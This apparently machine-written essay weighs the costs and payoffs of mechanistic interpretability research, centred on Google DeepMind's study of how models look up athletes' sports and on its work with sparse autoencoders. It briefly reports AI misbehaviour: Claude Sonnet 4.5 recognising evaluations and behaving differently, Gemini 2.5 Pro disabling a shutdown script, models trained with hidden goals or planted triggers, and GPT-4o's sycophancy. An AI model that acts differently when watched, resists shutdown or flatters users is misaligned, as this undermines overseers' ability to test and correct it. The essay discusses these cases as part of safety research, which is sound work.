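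Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the same team then spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). That April, Google DeepMind described the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Nanda does not say how many people took part, so outsiders cannot calculate the person-months spent.

The best-documented result is Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report using more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The collection covers every layer of two models and a few layers of a third. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released a successor covering every size of Gemma 3. Neither release seems to include a figure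 for staff time.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2024 | December 2025 |
| Data stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |

Training a single SAE takes far fewer resources than these totals suggest. With eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. But the SAE also needs the language model's vector for each token, and for one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, these vectors take up about 0.11 petabytes. The researchers calculated that storing vectors on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them.

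Researchers have also found ways to train large SAEs on less hardware. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* describes fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 features onto a single GPU by using less precise numbers for much of the training. The widest SAEs in Gemma Scope have the same number of features, and Lieberum and colleagues trained some of these on groups of 4 or 16 chips. The Goodfire experiment covered only one layer in each of two small models.

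Computational demands have shaped parameter decomposition from the start. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the first method, APD, "impractical on account of its computational cost". For VPD, the current method, Bushnaq and colleagues list 400,000 training steps of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long, or about 13 billion tokens in total. They had trained the language model itself on about 52 billion tokens. Comparing token counts understates the compute VPD needs, because each token also has to pass through the larger network that predicts which parts are important and through several altered versions of the model. They trained each comparison transcoder on only 500 million tokens, so some of VPD's advantage over the transcoders could come from longer training.

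Bushnaq and colleagues report training steps and batch sizes but not GPU-hours, and only for the final version of a method they changed many times during development. They list who did what, but not how long it took. In their announcement, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but they had decomposed only 28 million weights. They suggest that decomposing a model on a subset of its data might take much less compute. That could suit a study of athletes' names, although the two-sentence experiment on GPT-2 small showed that a method can find mechanisms that aren't in the model when it has too few examples to explain.

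### What came out of the athlete study

In a later review, Nanda still thought it had been a good idea to try to reverse-engineer facts in superposition, but he called the results "fairly negative" and said the work had taken much longer than it should have. He had seen only a few scattered examples of research that built on it. He thought the main benefit was that it turned him away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which he believed had improved his later research. Other evidence had also led him to make that change, so the project was only part of the reason. He was less sure that it had influenced people he did not manage or mentor.

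The study also produced reusable techniques, and Nanda singled out two. One is to run probes layer by layer to distinguish the layers that first add information from those that only amplify it. The other is to build a probe from the model's own weights, as the team did with attention head L16H20.

Guo and colleagues made the most direct use of the study when they edited facts about its athletes in the lookup layers of larger models. The study had explained almost none of the neurons, but it helped them choose where to edit.

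Researchers at Anthropic later traced the same prompt about Michael Jordan in one of their own models. Sanderson's video on how language models store facts brought the project to a much wider audience, which Nanda jokingly called the most important kind of impact.

Other suggestions seem not to have been followed up. One reader of the study proposed retraining layers 2 to 6 to change the sport the model gives for a single athlete, with a penalty on large changes to the weights, then checking which weights had changed. Repeating this for many athletes might show how widely each fact is spread and help to decide between the team's hypotheses. But the objection about louder facts applies here too, so the weights that change may not be the ones that stored the fact. Nobody seems to have published the experiment on Pythia.

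### What the larger investment returned

Nanda also has mixed views on the SAE work. He does not think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve how well SAEs reconstruct a model in an interpretable way. The research became more productive once the team asked what SAEs were good for. SAEs helped suggest unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods did better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change.

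He contrasts this with a project at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it had been detecting that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's internal vectors for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model was running. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so its behaviour became informative again. Nanda says ambitious reverse-engineering was useless here. This single success does not prove that cheap methods usually work better, but it cost a tiny fraction of what a collection like Gemma Scope does.

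Gemma Scope has also been useful, in many cases to people outside Google DeepMind. Lieberum and colleagues released it partly because few groups outside industry could afford to train a comparable set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Ferrando and colleagues used it to find features that mark familiar names, one of the clearer results about factual knowledge. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still used Gemma Scope's SAEs as a point of comparison.

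Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after Smith and colleagues announced that the team was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. These decisions are compatible, because a team can doubt that more research on a method is the best use of its time and still think the tools will help others.

### The wider dispute

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published the best-known criticism of the field's returns, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in AI Frontiers. They argued that the returns from a decade of substantial effort had been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should receive fewer resources.

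Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as evidence several methods that looked promising at first. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to different kinds in another dataset. A months-long DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the negative results on SAEs.

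The list mixes different kinds of work, since saliency maps do not try to explain a model's weights. It also includes no study of factual recall, although the athlete study would have suited the argument. The authors recommend instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop.

Two of their general arguments do apply to memorised facts. They think it unlikely that anyone could condense a model terabytes in size into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that any summary will lose the exceptions that no simple rule covers, and memorised facts are almost all such exceptions. But the constructed memories described earlier show that an explanation can separate how the facts are stored, which may take little space to describe, from the long list of facts.

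Three months later, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) replied to sceptics in general, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up trying to understand living things. He also lists cases in which interpretability improved models. In 2013, researchers used a new method for explaining image classifiers to build a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

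Potts doesn't discuss memorised facts either. Induction heads follow a rule that works on any repeated text, so their discovery is weak evidence that anyone can explain associations that follow no rule. The comparison with biology also helps less here, because the Google DeepMind team had full access to Pythia and to its own small memorising networks and still could not explain them. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

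On safety, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Potts admits that he cannot point to a success story. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the change in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not want all exploration to stop. The two sides disagree mostly about how much to invest in research that has not yet proved useful. Neither says how much the field spends, though Hendrycks and Hiscott mention "millions of dollars" across numerous projects.

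### Why the record is hard to read

Published work probably understates the effort needed to succeed. Suppose ten teams each spend six months trying to explain a stored fact, and only one succeeds and publishes. Readers will see six months of work, although the field spent five years. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in interpretability, but some negative results have nearly gone unreported. The Google DeepMind team left its experiments on memorising networks out of its fourth post because the results were all negative, and mentioned the outcome only briefly. Smith and colleagues released their results on SAEs informally because they did not consider them a good fit for a paper. The team's April 2024 update also collected replications and negative results that fell below its bar for a paper.

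Costs are also hard to assign to particular questions. Gemma Scope supports research on many subjects, and only a small part of that research concerns facts. Counting its whole cost would greatly overstate what the study of factual knowledge has cost, but there is no obvious way to choose a share. Returns are also hard to assign, since the probes developed for athletes are useful for properties unrelated to memorisation.

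Negative results are especially hard to value. If the athlete study stopped one other team from spending six or seven months on the same approach, it saved as much staff time as it took. But it could also have discouraged a team with a better idea. Potts is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research for a similar reason, since he worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to matter.

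The value of changing direction also depends on what people do instead. After the athlete study, the Google DeepMind team moved on to SAEs and eventually learned more about which tasks SAEs suit, but nobody knows what it would have achieved if it had kept working on the neurons.

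## How to judge when to stop

When the Google DeepMind team stopped trying to explain the athlete lookup, it could not tell whether an explanation was a few weeks away or did not exist. Others facing the same uncertainty can ask whether other work needs the explanation, whether their hypotheses still make predictions that could fail, whether the project has produced a result by an agreed date, and whether the remaining chance of success justifies the effort. For stored facts, these tests don't all support the same decision.

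### Whether other work needs the explanation

Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers can treat the early MLP layers as a black box, much as they already treat the table of token embeddings. Researchers ask what the table's vector for "Jordan" represents, not how the table computes it. This approach would not work for a whole language model, because nobody could list all the texts it might receive, but the names of known people and things are a far smaller set of inputs. The early layers also make little use of the words before a name, so all they seem to do there is add facts about the person or thing named. If so, someone who knows which facts the resulting vector contains would lose little by not knowing how the layers put them there.

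The difficulty is knowing which facts it contains. A probe finds only the properties someone thought to look for, and the team admitted that, without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to verify that researchers had found every fact. The team suggested checking how much of the model's performance on ordinary text the known facts can account for, but this check would miss rare facts. Suppose a fact matters for one token in 100 million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.0000001, which is far too little to notice. A deliberately planted fact, such as a name that triggers unusual behaviour, could easily be that rare.

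Brute force would help with short names. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token names, and a determined team could run all of them through the early layers. It probably couldn't run all 125 trillion three-token names. For those, an explanation that showed which names the weights respond to would be valuable, and no probe could replace it.

Researchers can sometimes find hidden information without such an explanation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the fastest used a sparse autoencoder, not an explanation of the weights. However, the teams had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task was a clever text search.

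One reader of the athlete study hoped that no interesting reasoning in a model depends much on memorisation that people can't interpret. If that is right, researchers could study the circuits that use facts without knowing how the model looks the facts up. The study's team invited others to find practical tasks that do require understanding computation in superposition. Guo and colleagues made progress on one obvious candidate, deleting a fact from the weights, knowing only which layers to train. Apart from addressing the worry about rare or planted facts, little work seems to need an explanation of how models look facts up.

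### Predictions that could fail

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge a series of theories rather than a single one. When an experiment contradicts a theory, its supporters can nearly always save it by changing some assumption. He called a research programme progressive if the changed theories also make new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if each change only accounts for the latest failure.

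In the work on athletes, both of Google DeepMind's original hypotheses did well by this standard because they made risky predictions. But the replacement, a weakened version of hash and lookup, doesn't specify how much information about the sport the early layers carry, so few results could contradict it.

Google DeepMind's remark about an endless sequence of ad hoc hypotheses describes a degenerating programme without using the term. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, so by their standard a hypothesis that fits every possible result would not be a mechanistic explanation.

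But when the team stopped, it had retreated from a strong hypothesis to a weak one only once or twice. It may have recognised a degenerating programme early, or it may have left before anyone could make the weaker hypothesis precise. A more precise version could, for example, specify how much of the sport information each layer adds, and could then be tested on athletes the team had not used.

Other work on stored facts still makes risky predictions. Yona and colleagues predicted that activating a single neuron would bring back facts about a person, which often worked in one model and mostly failed in others. Storage theory correctly predicted how the margins of constructed memories shrink as the memories fill up. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) contrast constructing memories with the "forensic" approach of trying to work out where a trained model's facts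 are. Storage theory's most important prediction for trained models, that their layers have a simple kernel, is still untested. So Lakatos's criterion counts against the athlete hypotheses, but not against every attempt to explain how weights store facts.

### A time limit and an objective task

Researchers can take years to recognise that a programme is degenerating. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends checking much earlier. In it, the mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead judge its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track something the researchers ultimately care about. If they want to find hidden goals in future AI systems, for example, a proxy task could be to find a goal that colleagues have planted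 in a current model.

The team still wants people to follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. They should choose a period in advance, ideally two weeks, and pause every few days to ask what they have found. When the time is up, they look for an objective task that confirms their insight. If they can't find one, they should try another approach or problem. They should extend the deadline at most once.

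A proxy task can test pure understanding, such as the ability to predict what an intervention will do, but it should not depend entirely on interpretability concepts. The team considers "this feature affects the model and looks like evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "adding this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

The team also recommends trying simple methods first. To investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that two conflicting instructions, to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown, had confused the model. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team answered its question without examining the model's weights.

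The athlete study began with a two-week sprint but lasted far longer. Under the new rules, the team might have stopped once it knew which layers look up an athlete's sport. A good proxy task for the next stage would have been to predict from the weights which made-up names the model mistakes for basketball players, or to change one athlete's sport by hand. The team did neither in the published study, so the project would have failed this test long before the team gave up.

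However, Google DeepMind also describes a success that a strict deadline could have prevented. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers explored for a month or two before they noticed a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant's persona. They found objective tasks only after that, such as using the direction to make the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team accepts that choosing a task at the start might have led nowhere. It thinks looser rules can work for Lindsey's group because the group has good judgement and early access to new models, where more is left to discover.

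Two weeks is a rule of thumb, and the team says the period should be longer when experiments take longer to give feedback, as in designing new model architectures. Explaining weights may also need longer, especially if it first requires training a transcoder or a parameter decomposition.

### The odds after six months

A deadline is a crude substitute for estimating whether more work is worthwhile. Suppose a team starts with a 30% belief that a problem is tractable with its method. If it is, the team has a 15% chance of solving it each month. If it isn't, the team will never solve it. With $p$ for the initial belief and $q$ for the monthly chance, the probability that the problem is tractable after $n$ failed months is

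$$p_n = \frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

After six months, $(1-q)^n$ is $0.85^6$, or about 0.38, so the probability is $0.113 / (0.113 + 0.7)$, or about 14%. The chance of solving the problem in the seventh month is 15% of that, about 2%. The last column of the table shows how many months of the team's work a solution must be worth to justify one more month.

| Failed months | Chance that the problem is tractable | Chance of solving it next month | Value needed to continue |
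|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.5% | 22 months |
| 3 | 21% | 3.1% | 32 months |
| 6 | 14% | 2.1% | 48 months |
| 12 | 6% | 0.9% | 116 months |

The chance of success only falls as the failures continue. So once another month of work isn't worthwhile, no later month will be either, unless something else changes, such as the tools or the cost of an experiment.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the monthly chance of success were 3% instead of 15%, six failed months would lower the probability that the problem is tractable only from 30% to 26%, so the team would have learned very little about whether an explanation exists. Slow progress can be a good reason to stop even when a problem is probably solvable, and it might be one here, since a solution would have to be worth about 127 months of work to justify the seventh month.

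The value of success is at least as hard to estimate. Knowing how one old model recalls athletes' sports is worth little in itself, but the team expected a solution to reveal general lessons about computation in superposition that other researchers could apply to many models. Anyone who leaves those lessons out of the estimate will stop too early.

Nanda has described his change of mind about the whole field in similar terms, telling 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it is a medium one. Wiblin, his interviewer, summarised his message as a warning that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda did not want people to give up on interpretability or invest much less in it. He thinks the useful applications do not require full understanding.

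### The case for persisting

All of these tests require researchers to recognise a promising line of work before it succeeds. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether they can in a comment on Google DeepMind's proposal. He argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to judge the impact of their theories before inventing them. He worried that focusing on impact steers people away from the curiosity that leads to such discoveries.

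Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the athlete study, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps rather than deep new theories. Most progress may be incremental even if a few unpredictable discoveries matter most, in which case a field needs some people working on each. The Google DeepMind team largely agrees. It concedes that short deadlines might mean missing breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about how much this matters. But it thinks curiosity-driven research already attracts more than its share of people because researchers enjoy it.

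If a project has to show a result in two weeks, researchers will also prefer questions they can answer in that time. If everyone followed this rule, the field could report a high success rate while hard problems, such as explaining 50,000 neurons, stayed unsolved. The team's advice to try another approach to the same problem after a failure reduces this danger, but only if people do that instead of switching to an easier problem.

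A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes a related risk. Research can be judged by what it reveals about a model or by whether it improves some measure of performance. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to meet both standards, but the post's author expects the second to crowd out the first. Researchers would do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then get worse results than simpler methods that ignore them. The athlete study would have looked worthless on a performance measure, although it refuted two plausible hypotheses. The criticism is weaker against proxy tasks that test predictions, since a correct prediction about an intervention is evidence of understanding.

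The most detailed defence of the ambitious goal came from Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse models. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after the Google DeepMind proposal, compares full understanding to debugging software with a proper debugger. Printing a few values gives programmers only small and sometimes misleading clues, while a debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time, but people who understand why it works have a better chance of noticing before it fails.

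Gao argues that the ambitious goal can be tested objectively. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from an explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can aim to make them stricter. As evidence of progress, he compares a circuit that researchers found in 2022, with over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with recent ones that explain similarly complex behaviour using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the recent circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to be sparse, and the 2022 researchers did not try to explain MLP layers, so we can learn little from either about how an ordinary model stores facts.

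One reply to Gao's post argued that no one can fully understand a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold. Facts are the clearest example of such detail. Answering even one question with certainty would also require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. But the objection is mostly about knowing everything a model has stored, and the constructed memories show that understanding how a layer stores facts is a separate matter.

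New tools can also revive a problem that looks dead. Lakatos's example was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was a notorious exception, and many chemists gave up on the idea. In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37. The chemists had measured correctly, but their methods could not separate the isotopes. Lakatos therefore thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters were honest about its record.

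Transcoders and parameter decomposition became available after the athlete study ended, and nobody seems to have applied either to the full set of athletes. Potts argues more broadly that scepticism about a particular new theory is acceptable, but scepticism about theories in general is a bad long-term bet. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic and writes that recent breakthroughs have given the field "a real chance of success". But he also warns that AI is advancing so quickly that interpretability could mature too late to matter. Nobody needed Prout's or Darwin's theories by a deadline, so their examples do not address that concern.

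### Cheaper attempts with AI agents

The effort needed to try again may now be falling. AI agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments by themselves, can already do some interpretability research. If they could repeat the work on athletes with a tenth of the effort, a solution would need to be worth only about 5 months of work in the example above, instead of 48, to justify continuing after six failed months.

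*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding features in a dictionary of 131,072. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, an agent wrote its own test passages, compared candidate features and submitted one. The table compares the best score any agent achieved with the score of features that experts chose.

| What the test measures | Best agent | Experts |
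|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steers the model's writing towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread the results. Agents with greater general ability tended to score higher overall (rank correlation 0.80), so stronger models will probably do better.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 small transformers that implement known programs. The agents knew which components mattered and had to explain what each one did. The best results were 79% for assigning components to one of five roles and 83% for identifying the overall task, though no single model achieved both. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses. Most failures came later, when they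 planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or failed to settle a question. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable validation is the main obstacle.

This is a serious limitation for the study of stored facts, which already had plenty of hypotheses. Pythia's lookup involves about 50,000 neurons and has no known answer to check against, whereas the circuits in that experiment had two components on average and a known answer. If agents tested 1,000 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 would pass. Agents could produce ad hoc hypotheses faster than people can reject them. Human checking would also limit the savings. If agents reduced a month of experiments to the equivalent of a tenth of a month's work, but a person needed half a month to check them, success would have to be worth about 29 months of work to justify continuing after six failed months.

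Good performance on well-known circuits may also be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that agents' apparent agreement with human experts hid deeper problems with the evaluation. One is that an agent may remember a published explanation instead of discovering it. For example, an agent asked about Michael Jordan's sport could have read the Google DeepMind posts during training.

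It is also unclear whether interpretability agents benefit from looking inside models at all. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that current mechanistic tools do not give them clear gains. Studying only a model's behaviour, as some agents do, can be enough to predict what the model will do but does not explain how its weights store a fact.

Agents now seem most useful for repeating a fixed procedure with a clear measurement, such as retraining Pythia's lookup layers for one athlete at a time, which has been proposed but not tried. A memory constructed by a known method would be a sensible first test of both parameter decomposition and agents' ability to produce open-ended explanations.

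If AI agents improve quickly, it may also make sense to pause and return later. A reader who agreed with Gao suggested calling a research agenda promising if ten years of effort, perhaps including a lot of AI labour, could produce useful results. By that standard, slow progress today is not a strong reason to abandon the problem, though it may be a reason not to spend many months on it by hand.

### Projects, methods and goals

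A team can end a project, abandon a method or give up the goal, and each decision requires different evidence. Much of the disagreement about when to stop comes from treating these decisions as one.

Extending the earlier example shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a readable explanation of the lookup exists and, if it does, a 60% chance that a particular method can find it. The method then has a 30% chance of being able to succeed, as before. After six failed months, this falls to 14%, but the chance that an explanation exists falls only to 39%. The failure therefore justifies abandoning the method, but it is only modest evidence against the goal of finding an explanation.

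In 2023, the Google DeepMind team ended its project on athletes and stopped testing hypotheses about the neurons by hand. Two years later, it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, but it wrote that ambitious reverse-engineering should be "one bet among several" and did not ask the field to stop. Nanda likewise tells researchers who have produced nothing in two weeks that they can try a different approach to the same problem.

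Giving up the goal would require either a convincing argument that no short explanation exists or the failure of several very different methods. In the example, if three methods each had an independent 60% chance of being suitable and each failed for six months, the chance that an explanation exists would fall from 50% to 20%. But real methods are rarely independent. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all produce descriptions in which only a few parts are active at a time. If a model's lookup has no such description, all three could fail even if a different kind of explanation exists.
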